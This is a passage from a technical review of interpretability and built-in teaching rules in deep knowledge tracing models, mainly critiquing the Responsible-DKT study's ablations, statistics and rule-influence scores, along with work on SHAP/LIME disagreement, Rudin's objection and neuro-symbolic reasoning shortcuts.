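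An LSTM's gates add another difficulty because they multiply values instead of adding them. Lu and colleagues assign all the relevance to the value that passes through a gate and none to the gate itself. If a wrong answer closes the forget gate and so erases the record of earlier correct answers, that may be the main reason the prediction falls, but the wrong answer gets no relevance for that effect.

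Lu and colleagues tested the scores on 34,311 sequences for which the network had correctly predicted the fifteenth answer from the first fourteen. In most sequences, at least 90% of the scores had the expected sign, positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The explanations therefore look plausible, but this may count against their faithfulness, because Yeung and Yeung found that about a third of DKT's updates on data from the same tutor and school year went the wrong way. The scores concern the final prediction, while Yeung and Yeung measured the change after each answer. Still, an explanation that nearly always has the sensible sign could hide faulty updates that a teacher needs to know about.

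A second test provides better evidence because it changes the input by deleting answers. When the network had correctly predicted success, Lu and colleagues deleted the answers with the highest relevance first. When it had correctly predicted failure, they started with the lowest. Accuracy fell significantly in these cases, while the same procedure improved accuracy on sequences the network had got wrong. They compared this with random deletion, but a tougher comparison would be to delete right answers first without using relevance. Since nearly all right answers have positive relevance scores, this might do almost as well.

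### Explanations that disagree

Users of these methods also have to decide which one to believe. *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, 2022) applied LIME and SHAP to neural networks that predict student success in online courses. The two methods disagreed significantly about what mattered, and in interviews, 26 university educators did not agree on which explanations to trust. *Evaluating the Explainers*, a study of LSTMs for the same task, found that the choice of method affected the interpretation even more than the choice of course did. At least some of these explanations must therefore mislead users about what the network relies on, unless the methods measure different things, and users seldom know whether they do.

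In 2024, Hooshyar and Yang extracted knowledge from trained educational networks and compared it with the output of SHAP and LIME. *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (2025) describes the result as major inconsistencies in reliability and fidelity. This challenges SHAP and LIME more directly than a disagreement between two explainers would, because the comparison is with knowledge taken from the network itself. But extraction can go wrong too, as the work on automata showed, so a mismatch does not prove that SHAP and LIME are at fault. Deleting or changing the inputs that each method identifies as important would help to show which is more faithful to the network.

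### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that better explainers would not solve the problem. An explanation that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

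An explanation that matched all of a model's outputs could still misrepresent how the model works, because it could use different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explainer might reproduce the predictions using race and give the false impression that the model relies on it. She would call such results summaries of predictions, not explanations.

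This argument is strongest against an explainer built to imitate the whole network. A Shapley value measures only how much the prediction changes on average when an answer is added, and for the toy network it was exact. That may be all a teacher needs to find out whether last week's mistakes lowered a prediction. But a teacher who knows that the pupil was ill last week has to decide how far to discount those mistakes, and Rudin points out that opaque models make it hard to combine a prediction with information from outside the data.

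Rudin also argues that readable models need not predict worse. When the inputs have clear meanings, she finds little difference in performance between complex and simple models. In her team's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. Some results in knowledge tracing support her view. Khajah's extended Bayesian models came close to the best available on most data sets, and Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, showed that replacing DKT's output stage with a simpler one can improve its predictions. The steel rolling mill is a counterexample so far, since the transformer there predicted much better than the best readable rules.

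Her objection also applies to most rule injection. She wants models with no opaque part, but Responsible-DKT keeps its recurrent layers and RUNES keeps its residual network. Adding a readable rule to such a model reveals one contribution to the prediction, but a teacher who wants to understand the rest still needs SHAP, LIME or a similar method.

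## How much the rules improve predictions of student answers

A partly opaque model may still be worth having if its rules improve its predictions. Hooshyar and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 for Responsible-DKT with all the training data, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary recurrent network. The gain is large compared with that of DKT+, whose extra loss terms never raised the AUC by more than 0.019. It is much less clear whether the two mastery rules produced the gain.

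### Three models and 30 test pupils

The data are 21,471 answers that 167 Estonian sixth-graders gave in September 2021. Hooshyar and colleagues dropped the 17 pupils with only one answer and divided the rest into 105 for training, 15 for validation and 30 for testing. They compared three models:

- Responsible-DKT has the two mastery rules and the average of the pupil's past on the item.
- The rule-free hybrid, BaseNS-DKT, is the same PyNeuraLogic program without the rules.
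- The plain network, Classic-DKT, is an ordinary recurrent network in PyTorch, a standard library. It has the same embedding size, number of recurrent layers and learning rate.

Each model was trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of the training data, with histories limited to 10, 50, 100 or 475 answers. The limit of 10 simulates a pupil who has just started, while the limit of 475 shortens only the 11 longest histories. Each cell in the table gives the AUC for Responsible-DKT, the plain network and the rule-free hybrid, in that order.

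| Longest history | 10% of the training data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 answers | 0.80 / 0.73 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.75 / 0.78 |
| 50 answers | 0.85 / 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.76 / 0.73 |
| 100 answers | 0.87 / 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.88 / 0.76 / 0.76 |
| 475 answers | 0.88 / 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.78 |

Responsible-DKT had the highest AUC in all twelve settings. With the longest histories, it reached an AUC of 0.88 after training on 10% of the data, while the plain network reached 0.80 after training on all of it. Its rules came from ideas about teaching, whereas some of the process-monitoring experiments used rules mined from the test cases.

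Responsible-DKT's lead over the plain network shrinks with more training data only for the longest histories, where it falls from 0.12 to 0.09. With histories of 10 answers it grows from 0.07 to 0.11, and with histories of intermediate length it hardly changes. Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that domain knowledge can compensate for a shortage of data, but if that were the main reason for the lead, it should shrink for the shorter histories too. Something in Responsible-DKT seems to provide information that the plain network does not extract even from the data of all 105 training pupils.

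### Where the plain network did better

According to Hooshyar and colleagues, their model beats the others on AUC, accuracy and the detection of low performance, regardless of the training share or the length of the histories. Their own results contradict this in the smallest setting, with 10% of the data and histories of 10 answers:

| | Responsible-DKT | Plain network | Rule-free hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
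| AUC | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Share of wrong answers predicted (recall) | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Share of "wrong" predictions that were right (precision) | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The published rates are consistent with a test of about 236 predictions, in which students answered wrongly 49 times. If so, Responsible-DKT correctly predicted 9 of the 49 wrong answers and the plain network 23. Each also predicted a wrong answer 12 times when the student was right. Always predicting a right answer would have given an accuracy of 0.79, slightly higher than Responsible-DKT's.

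A model can have a higher AUC than another and still miss more wrong answers, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model gives 0.6 to every pupil who will fail and 0.8 to every pupil who will succeed, its AUC is perfect, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it predicts success for all of them. Responsible-DKT may have had this problem, in which case a different cut-off would help. Hooshyar and colleagues used 0.5 throughout here, although in their study of language models they fitted a separate cut-off to each model for part of the analysis.

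The problem mostly disappears with more data. With histories of 10 answers and half the training data, Responsible-DKT predicted 24 of the 49 wrong answers and the plain network predicted 25. With all the training data, Responsible-DKT predicted 31 and the plain network 22. Responsible-DKT also had higher recall in every setting with longer histories. But the plain network gave more useful warnings when there were only about ten pupils with a few answers each, and a school starting with that little data is a natural user of a method meant to work with little data.

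### How much could be chance

Hooshyar and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. This matters because random starting weights alone can produce an apparent gain, as Krishna and colleagues showed for the "A but B" rule.

Some of the differences are small. With all the training data and histories of 10 answers, Responsible-DKT made 36 mistakes in about 236 predictions, the plain network 43 and the rule-free hybrid 53. The seven-mistake difference between Responsible-DKT and the plain network could easily be luck. By a standard approximation that treats all the predictions as independent, the 95% margin of error on each AUC at this history length is between 0.05 and 0.09. The true margins are probably wider, because each pupil contributes several predictions.

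Longer histories provide thousands of predictions, but these come from the same 30 pupils, and the pupils with the most answers count most. The twelve settings also share these pupils, so their results are not independent.

The two models without rules give a rough idea of the noise. At a limit of 50 answers, the AUC of the rule-free hybrid fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when the training data doubled. The two models should be nearly the same network, but they differ by 0.17 in the smallest setting. That is more than Responsible-DKT ever gained over the plain network. Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that differences in training, such as whether a model processes whole histories or small batches, may explain such gaps. Whatever the cause, the comparison of 0.80 with 0.56 is weak evidence about the effect of the rules.

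Responsible-DKT scores 0.11 to 0.13 higher than the plain network in ten of the twelve settings. Each setting required training a new model, so one lucky initialization can't explain such a consistent gain. The gain is probably real for these students, but nobody has shown that it would be as large for others.

### What else the rule-free model lacks

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a model and measure how much worse the model performs. Hooshyar and colleagues present the rule-free hybrid as an ablation and attribute the difference in performance between it and the full model to the teaching rules. This attribution is justified only if they removed nothing besides the rules.

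The paper lists the averaged item history among the symbolic rules and reports removing the rule module. Its description of what remains includes the inputs, embeddings, recurrent layers and final sigmoid, but not the average. The paper doesn't explicitly state that the average was removed, but the hybrid most likely lost both the average and the mastery rules, neither of which the plain network has.

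The average could account for much of the gain. It summarises how the pupil has done on the very quiz that comes next, and the plain network may be unable to use that information. Its published formula is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \sigma(W h_t + e_{x_{t+1}})$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $e_{x_{t+1}}$ is the embedding of the next quiz. A further linear layer presumably turns the sum into a single number. If so, the logit is the sum of one amount that depends only on the pupil's history and another that depends only on the next quiz.

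Suppose a pupil has failed quiz 954 twice and has never tried quiz 613. The network can lower the pupil's logits for all quizzes, and it can learn that quiz 954 is hard for everybody. But it cannot lower this pupil's logit for quiz 954 more than the one for quiz 613. More training data would not remove this limitation, which would explain why Responsible-DKT's lead hardly shrinks with more data. The original DKT does not have this limitation, because it has a separate output for each exercise. Hooshyar and colleagues may have used a more flexible output than the formula suggests, in which case this explanation would be weaker.

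The mastery rules also use the pupil's record on the next quiz, so they could correct the same weakness. But the average applies more often because it is available as soon as a pupil repeats a quiz, while the mastery rules need two right answers or three wrong ones.

This difference shows up when Hooshyar and colleagues divide each history into an early, a middle and a late part and give the share of mistakes in each:

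| Mistakes (%) | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories of 10: Responsible-DKT | 17.6 | 10.4 | 18.5 |
| Histories of 10: plain network | 23.0 | 16.9 | 16.0 |
| Histories of 10: rule-free hybrid | 23.0 | 20.8 | 24.7 |
| Histories of up to 475: Responsible-DKT | 14.4 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Histories of up to 475: plain network | 18.9 | 15.4 | 15.0 |
| Histories of up to 475: rule-free hybrid | 21.2 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

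With long histories, Responsible-DKT improves most over the plain network in the early part of the history. Mistakes there matter because a tutoring program may set exercises at the wrong level before it has enough answers to judge the pupil. With histories of 10, the early part covers roughly the second to fourth answers. The "mastered" rule cannot affect any prediction before the third answer, and the "not mastered" rule cannot affect any before the fourth. The early gain at this length is therefore more likely to come from the average, or from a difference in training, than from the mastery rules. However, the gain is only four fewer mistakes in 74 predictions, so it is weak evidence.

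It matters whether the teaching rules or the average produced most of the gain. An expert can read and dispute a rule such as "Three wrong answers mean that the pupil has not mastered this". The average can't be read in this way, and a programmer could add it to any network without symbolic rules. If it produced most of the gain, the experiment would mainly show that a pupil's record on a quiz helps predict their next attempt at it.

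### Giving the plain network the same information

A fairer baseline would also receive the pupil's earlier successes and failures on the quiz being predicted. Hooshyar and colleagues did not test one, but other work on knowledge tracing suggests it would do well. In large data sets from ASSISTments and Berkeley, Vie and Kashima found that a logistic regression on counts of a pupil's successes and failures on each skill was among the best models. In *Do we need to go Deep?*, Mandalapu, Gong and Chen (2021) found that logistic regression with carefully designed inputs beat deep networks on EdNet, the largest public data set of pupils' answers at the time.

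Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) had already argued in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* that DKT's advantage over Bayesian knowledge tracing did not come from discovering new representations of knowledge, and that simpler models could perform just as well. If so, a network without an obvious count lacks something more basic than teaching rules.

Counts of successes and failures are not always enough to predict answers well. On a small data set about fractions, with only 20 items attempted per pupil, Vie and Kashima's best model used a recurrent network. They suggest that with so few answers, the order of successes and failures distinguishes pupils better than totals do. The Estonian data are also small, so a plain network with counts might still predict less accurately than Responsible-DKT. The mastery rules depend partly on order, since two right answers in a row differ from two separated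 by a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on airline enquiries. Giving a gated network the rules' results as inputs closed about three fifths of its gap to the rule-based network. If the same held for students' answers, most of the lead of 0.07 to 0.13 would disappear.

### Predictions that move the expected way

Hooshyar and colleagues also claim that the rules make predictions more reliable over time. They measure inconsistency (the share of changes in the predicted probability that go in the wrong direction) and volatility (the average size of the change between consecutive attempts at the same skill). The table cells again show results for Responsible-DKT, the plain network and the rule-free hybrid.

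| Longest history | Inconsistency | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 answers | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.12 / 0.12 |
| 50 answers | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.17 / 0.13 / 0.09 |
| 100 answers | 0.36 / 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.11 |
| 475 answers | 0.36 / 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.17 / 0.13 / 0.11 |

Responsible-DKT has the lowest inconsistency at every length, but this may follow from its design. If the weights of the mastery rules have the intended signs, the rules raise the prediction after right answers and lower it after wrong ones, which is what the measure counts as consistent. The pupil's average success rate can have the same effect. If a pupil has got a quiz right in two of three attempts, the rate is 0.67. Another right answer raises it to 0.75, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.50. A model that predicted only this rate would never move in the wrong direction on that quiz, however poor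 its predictions were. A low score therefore confirms that the rules move predictions in the intended direction, but it does not show that the model estimates the pupil's knowledge more accurately.

This argument depends on the measure comparing each change in a prediction with the answer the pupil has just given. Hooshyar and colleagues define it that way in their study of language models. In the paper on Responsible-DKT they refer to "the correctness of the subsequent response", although their example is a prediction that rises after an incorrect answer. Suppose a prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.45 after a wrong answer, and the pupil then gets the next question right. The fall is consistent with the first answer but not with the second. If they used the next answer, the score is another measure of accuracy, and the rules could not improve it simply by moving predictions in line with past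 answers.

Even with the rules, more than a third of the changes count as inconsistent. Many of these changes may be sensible. The model predicts results on individual quizzes, but volatility compares attempts at the same skill, and inconsistency probably uses the same pairs. For example, a pupil might get an easy fractions quiz right and then face a hard one. The prediction could reasonably fall from 0.9 to 0.6, but this would count as a change in the wrong direction.

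The rules also make the predictions jump more. Hooshyar and colleagues see this as a proper response to evidence. They may be right, but a tutoring program that reacts to every jump could keep switching between easy and hard exercises. The comparison omits DKT+, which would have been the most informative baseline because it improved the direction of updates while making the changes smaller.

### An expert's network inside a knowledge tracer

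Hooshyar and colleagues cite two earlier hybrids as further evidence that knowledge helps when educational data are scarce or uneven. Tato and Nkambou (2022) describe one in *Infusing Expert Knowledge Into a Deep Neural Network Using Attention Mechanism*. They worked with Logic-Muse, a program that teaches logical reasoning, and had answers from 294 people to 48 exercises of 16 types. In one type, people are told that anyone who jumps into a pool gets wet and that John is wet. The right answer is that they can't tell whether John jumped in, but most people get such questions wrong.

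Experts had built a Bayesian network, a diagram of skills linked by probabilities, that uses a person's answers to estimate how likely they are to have mastered each of the 16 types. Tato and Nkambou fed these estimates to an LSTM through an attention layer, which compares them with the LSTM's output to calculate how much weight each estimate should get. A final layer combines the weighted estimates, the original estimates and the LSTM's output into a prediction.

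Averaged over 20 runs, accuracy was 74% for DKT and 82% for the hybrid. However, DKT was a weak baseline that had apparently learned little more than which questions were hard. On seven of the eight hardest types, it never correctly predicted a right answer, giving it an F1 score of 0 for right answers. Based on the published success rates, always predicting the more common result for each of the 16 types would be 76% accurate across all participants.

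A later paper on the same participants contains the missing ablation. Nkambou, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Logical Reasoning Using an Intelligent Tutoring System*, added a version of DKT without expert knowledge but with a mask on the training loss, intended to improve predictions on very hard and very easy skills:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average F1 for right answers on six hard types |
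|---|---|---|
| DKT | 74 | 0 |
| DKT with the mask | 80 | 0.47 |
| DKT with the mask and the expert network | 82 | 0.69 |

The mask alone accounts for six of the eight points gained in accuracy. The hybrid's scores in the two papers are nearly identical, so the 2022 model probably had the mask too, and most of its overall gain probably did not come from the experts. The expert network helped more with predicting right answers on hard questions, which are rare in the data. This supports the more limited claim that expert knowledge helps with cases the network has seldom seen.

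In a second experiment, Tato and Nkambou had models classify transcripts of 678 spoken answers to social dilemmas into five levels of moral reasoning. The expert knowledge consisted of scores for how closely an answer matched the official description of each level. A convolutional network was 53% accurate without these scores, 62% with the scores as ordinary extra inputs, and 65% with the attention layer as well. For an LSTM, the figures were 43%, 53% and 60%. Adding the scores as ordinary inputs therefore accounted for 9 of the 12 points gained by the convolutional network and 10 of the 17 gained by the LSTM. This suggests that the information matters at least as much as the special way of building it in, a comparison that the study of Responsible-DKT lacks.

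### Logic that chooses the training examples

The other hybrid that Hooshyar and colleagues cite, from *Student Strategy Prediction using a Neuro-Symbolic Approach* (Shakya, Rus and Venugopal, 2021), predicts the sequence of skills a pupil will use to solve a problem, not whether the answer will be right. The paper's larger data set has 1.6 million records from 6,043 pupils who used Mathia, an online mathematics tutor.

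The formulas are written in Markov logic, a language of weighted rules. One formula states that a pupil who uses a skill on one problem will use it on other problems from the same part of the curriculum. Normally a weight is learned for each formula, but this was not feasible with so much data, so every formula was given the same weight. The formulas only determine which pupils, problems and skills are connected. A separate program turns these connections into embeddings, so that pupils who solve problems in similar ways get similar vectors.

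The program then groups similar pupils and problems and picks a few examples from each group to train an LSTM. In the adaptive version, it picks more examples from the groups where the LSTM still makes large errors. The trained LSTM contains no rules, so the method resembles those that use rules only as a training signal.

An LSTM without the embeddings learned from the logical formulas had an accuracy below 10%, while most versions with them scored well above 50% on the ten largest units of the course. But the LSTM without them represented each student and problem only by a one-hot vector, which contains no information about which students or problems are similar. Shakya and colleagues did not test embeddings learned without the formulas, so the gain may come from having good embeddings rather than from the logic.

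The effect of how the examples are chosen is easier to isolate, because all the versions in that comparison use the same embeddings. Averaged over the ten units, accuracy was 70.7% with randomly chosen examples and 77.8% with the adaptive method. Half of that gain comes from one unit, on operations with rational numbers, where accuracy rose from 31% to 66%. Random choice did better on the two units about solving equations. The adaptive method also learned faster, doing better after about half an hour than random choice did after three. Shakya and colleagues repeated their main experiments ten times and reported how much the results varied, which Hooshyar and colleagues did not do for Responsible-DKT.

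### The missing comparisons

If the rule-free hybrid does lack the average, Hooshyar and colleagues have tested only two of the four combinations of their additions. The table shows the AUC with all the data and the longest histories:

| | Without the average | With the average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mastery rules | 0.78 | Not tested |
| With the mastery rules | Not tested | 0.89 |

Filling in the two empty cells would show where the gain comes from. If the average alone reached 0.88, the mastery rules would add almost nothing to accuracy. If the mastery rules alone reached 0.88, the original claim would be largely right. Both could also score well because they carry much of the same information, in which case the gain couldn't be attributed to either one alone.

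Two more models would show whether the symbolic form matters. One is the plain network with extra inputs for the pupil's earlier successes and failures on the next quiz, as counts, and for whether each mastery rule applies. The other is a logistic regression on the same inputs, which a teacher could read more easily than any of the three networks. It would also help to test a version with meaningless rules, such as ones that look up the pupil's record on a randomly chosen quiz. If these rules also raised the AUC, the gain would come from the extra connections rather than from what the rules express.

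Each model needs many random starts and several splits of the students into training and test groups. Margins of error should come from resampling students rather than individual answers, because answers from the same student are related. This would be easier with a public data set such as ASSISTments, which has thousands of students, than with 30 test students from one platform.

Hooshyar and colleagues could check where the gain comes from, without further training, by dividing the existing test predictions into first attempts and repeats. When a pupil attempts a quiz for the first time, neither the average nor the mastery rules can apply, so Responsible-DKT relies on its recurrent layers. If the rules or the average produce the gain directly, most of it should appear on the repeats. An equally large gain on first attempts would mean that the recurrent layers had trained better.

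## Whether rule weights and scores show what the model relies on

Hooshyar and colleagues claim that the rules in Responsible-DKT both improve predictions on average and help teachers understand individual ones, though a rule can do the first without doing much of the second. They describe each part of the model as a distinct path through the computation with identifiable weights, so that researchers can trace how it made a prediction. From their scores for the rules, they conclude that repeated wrong answers affect the model's updates more than repeated right ones, but this conclusion depends on which score one uses.

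### Four measures of a rule's influence

A rule's weight scales its output and is the same for every pupil. Its activation is that output, which can vary from case to case. The gradient at the rule measures how much the loss or the prediction would change if the activation changed slightly. The effect of removal is the difference between the prediction with the rule and without it.

These numbers can rank rules quite differently. In the invented example below, each of four rules applies to a different pupil, and all four pupils answer correctly. The prediction $p$ is the sigmoid of the neural logit plus the rule's weight times its activation. The gradient column gives the size of the loss gradient with respect to the activation, $|p - y| \cdot |w|$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and $w$ is the rule's weight.

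| Rule | Neural logit | Weight | Activation | Gradient | Prediction with the rule | Prediction without it | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | −4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| D | −0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Rule A has the largest weight, but it hardly activates, and the neural path was already confident. Rule B has the largest activation but a tiny weight. Rule C has the largest gradient because the prediction was badly wrong, although the rule contributed almost nothing. Rule D has the largest effect, and without it the model would have predicted wrongly.

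A teacher who asks whether a rule made a difference to a prediction wants to know whether the prediction would change if the rule were removed. In a model that adds up its logits, this is easy to compute from the rule's weight, its activation and the total logit.

### The rule scores for Responsible-DKT

Hooshyar and colleagues report each rule's average activation, its average gradient and how often it appears in the networks. They don't report the effect of removing a rule, and the paper's text and tables don't give the trained weights. This report adds the last two columns below. The first multiplies the activation by the gradient, which roughly estimates how much the loss would change if one application of the rule were removed. The second multiplies that result by the count.

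| Rule | Activation | Gradient | Count | Activation × gradient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged history | 1.9947 | 0.0008 | 284 | 0.0016 | 0.45 |
| Mastered | 1.6692 | 0.0004 | 219 | 0.0007 | 0.15 |
| Not mastered | 1.8557 | 0.0016 | 49 | 0.0030 | 0.15 |

Repeated failure ("not mastered") has more than four times the estimated influence of repeated success ("mastered") each time it applies, and nearly twice that of the averaged history. But "not mastered" seldom applies. Across the data set, the two mastery rules each account for about 20% of the three rules' total influence, and the averaged history accounts for about 61%.

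The paper rounds the gradients to four decimal places, which leaves only one or two significant digits. The total for "mastered" could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.16, and the total for "not mastered" from 0.14 to 0.15, so either could be larger. The averaged history's lead is too large to come from rounding. All these products are rough, however, because multiplying two averages is not the same as averaging the products for individual cases.

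In a note under the table, Hooshyar and colleagues describe the gradients as the sensitivity of the model's predictions to each rule, but they computed them on the loss, so the gradients also grow with the model's error. Suppose both mastery rules have weights of the same size, and the model predicts a right answer with probability 0.9 when "mastered" applies and 0.5 when "not mastered" applies. If both probabilities are accurate, the average error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "mastered" and 0.5 for "not mastered". The gradient for "not mastered" would then be nearly three times as large, although the rules are equally strong. Much of the reported fourfold difference could arise this way, because pupils who keep failing a quiz are probably harder to predict than pupils who keep passing it.

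Taking absolute values hides the direction of a rule's effect. If "not mastered" had ended up with a positive weight, its row in the table could look the same. The trained weights would show whether the effect is positive or negative.

The activations are also puzzling, because a rule node with PyNeuraLogic's default settings applies tanh and cannot output more than 1, yet all three averages are far above that. The nodes may hold vectors, with the table giving the vectors' lengths. The averaged history is built from combined embeddings, each with 16 sigmoid outputs. If those outputs are all close to 0.5, the length is about √(16 × 0.25) = 2, almost exactly the reported 1.9947. The score would then mostly reflect how many numbers each embedding contains. With 64 instead of 16, it would be about 4, even if the averaged history had no effect on the prediction.

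It is also unclear which version of the rules the table describes. With their normal thresholds, the mastery rules should apply much less often than the averaged history. Yet the two mastery rules together appear 268 times, compared with 284 for the average. The paper's diagram of the network and its plot of one pupil's predictions use simplified rules, which a single answer triggers. The counts would be this close with those rules. They could also be this close if the model predicted by skill instead of by quiz, or if the program counted several copies of a rule for one prediction. The plot also uses fixed weights, so neither illustration shows the rules as they were after training.

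### Explaining one prediction

For a single prediction, Hooshyar and colleagues multiply each input fact by its gradient and add up the results for each earlier answer. Their example is a test pupil who answered ten questions on adding and subtracting fractions. On the fifth question, the model correctly predicted a mistake, and all the earlier answers pushed it towards that prediction, especially the first and third. On the tenth, most earlier answers pushed the model towards predicting a correct answer, but not strongly enough, and it wrongly predicted another mistake.

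In both cases, the pupil's most recent answer had the least influence. This is odd for a model meant to follow a pupil's progress, and in Lu and colleagues' example the latest answers mattered most. The possible extra time shift in the published equations could explain this, because it would keep the latest answer from reaching the recurrent layers. Two predictions for one pupil are too few to establish this, but they give the developers a reason to check the code.

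Multiplying an input by its gradient approximates the effect of removing it, but the approximation is accurate only for small contributions. If "not mastered" contributes −1.2 and lowers a prediction from 0.60 to 0.31, the method estimates a drop of 0.26, close to the actual 0.29. If it contributes −6 and lowers a prediction from 0.95 to 0.05, the method estimates a drop of 0.27, far below the actual 0.9. The method would therefore understate a rule's effect most when the rule overrides the rest of the model.

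The method also works on any network that trains by gradient descent. Hooshyar and colleagues applied it only to Responsible-DKT because they consider the plain network's intermediate reasoning too inaccessible. But they could have produced the same kind of chart of earlier answers for the plain network. The rules make a narrower contribution by allowing a named rule to receive its own score.

Hooshyar and colleagues also rank skills and quizzes by summing gradients over the whole data set. They conclude that the model relies on a small group of fraction skills, because the basics of fractions rank first, followed by adding and subtracting fractions. But the histories in this analysis have at most ten answers. If most pupils practised fractions at the start of the school year, those skills would appear in nearly every history and could top the ranking even if each answer mattered little.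 Averaging the gradients per answer would be more informative than summing them.

### Different weights for the same effect

Even if Hooshyar and colleagues published the trained weights, a reader could not assume that a larger weight means a larger effect, because the recurrent layers can learn part of what the rules express.

*deepregression* (2021) presents software for training a readable regression together with a neural network. Its demonstration uses 1,000 data points whose outcome is twice the input plus random noise. An ordinary regression estimated the input's weight at 2.01. When a neural network received the same input and trained alongside the regression, the regression's weight was only 0.91, presumably because the network had learned the rest. With a correction that stops the network from representing anything the regression can express, the weight was 2.00.

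A second demonstration in the same paper gave the network the input under a different name, so the software did not detect the overlap and applied no correction. The weight was 1.74, compared with 0.91 in an otherwise identical set-up. The effect had not changed, but anyone comparing the two weights would have thought it had almost doubled.

*A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* applies a correction after training. It fits a regression that predicts the neural part's output from the readable features, then transfers whatever the regression explains to the readable weights. If the recurrent layers offset a rule's contribution of −1.2 by adding 0.8, the corrected contribution would be −0.4, the total effect. However, if the recurrent layers give weak pupils lower logits in general, and weak pupils fail three times more often, the correction assigns that difference to the rule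 as well.

A weight can also change without affecting any prediction. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) discusses networks whose units output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction the same, and training can drift between these settings for no benefit. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this rescaling does not keep predictions exactly the same for sigmoid and tanh units.

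That exception does not help much with on-off rules. In PyNeuraLogic, a rule can have one weight on its condition, inside the tanh, and another on its conclusion, outside it. If the condition always has a value of 1 when the rule applies, a weight of 0.5 inside and 2 outside contributes tanh(0.5) × 2 ≈ 0.92, and a weight of 1 inside and 1.21 outside also contributes about 0.92. The rule therefore has no single weight, and a table that lists only the outer weights could make one of two equivalent rules look much stronger.

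Rescaling also changes the gradients, as *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves for one type of network. If a rule's activation doubles and the next weight halves, the gradient at the rule also halves. The product of the activation and the gradient stays the same, so it is a safer basis for comparing rules than either number alone.

### Readable names for unreadable values

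The averaged history has a different problem. Debot and Marra distinguish two properties that people often treat as one. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can follow how it combines its inputs, and representationally interpretable if the inputs themselves mean something to a person. In their example, anybody can follow the model's weighted sum, but the sum explains nothing because one of its inputs is an unnamed neuron that already encodes the answer.

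The averaged history, with its 16 unnamed numbers, is similar, but it has the largest total in the recalculated table. It is the one rule whose value teachers cannot check, and by that estimate it accounts for most of the influence that the paper credits to symbolic rules.

Even a clearly named condition can acquire another meaning when a network has to learn it, as with the robot that could mistake pickaxes for gems. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed these reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches the right answers using concepts that don't match their names. The shortcuts are optimal solutions of the training objective, so training longer or more carefully does not remove them.

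*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the network learns only whether the car should have stopped. Its "red light" concept may respond to pedestrians as well, and every decision will still be correct. The model's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian will then be that there was a red light.

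The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. For example, a new rule might let the car go in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. Because the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the car would go even with a pedestrian there. Accuracy on the original task does not reveal this danger. According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a shortcut exists depends on the rules, the range of the training data, the functions the network can learn and the loss. Labelling the concepts directly helps but is expensive, and a cheap, effective alternative is still an open problem.

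Learning the rules along with the concepts does not necessarily help. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) reviews work on joint shortcuts, which can arise when a model learns both. It also describes a problem with treating concepts as independent, which many systems do for simplicity. Suppose the input shows that a pedestrian or a red light is present, but not which. If the network gives each a probability of 0.5, independence implies a 25% chance that neither is there. The model can avoid this only by giving one of them a probability of 1, so it cannot represent uncertainty about what the concept means. In their experiments, Takemura and Inoue found that the way a system connects its rules to the network is critical for reducing shortcuts.

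The mastery rules of Responsible-DKT avoid this problem because when they apply depends on a fixed count of recorded answers, although a teacher may read more into "not mastered" than the count justifies. Some extensions that Hooshyar and colleagues propose would be more vulnerable because they add hidden states, such as fatigue and engagement, that the records do not label. If fatigue and lack of engagement both lowered the predicted chance of a right answer, the network could swap the two without losing accuracy. A teacher might then mistake a bored pupil for a tired one and let them rest.

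### What defenders of built-in rules can reply

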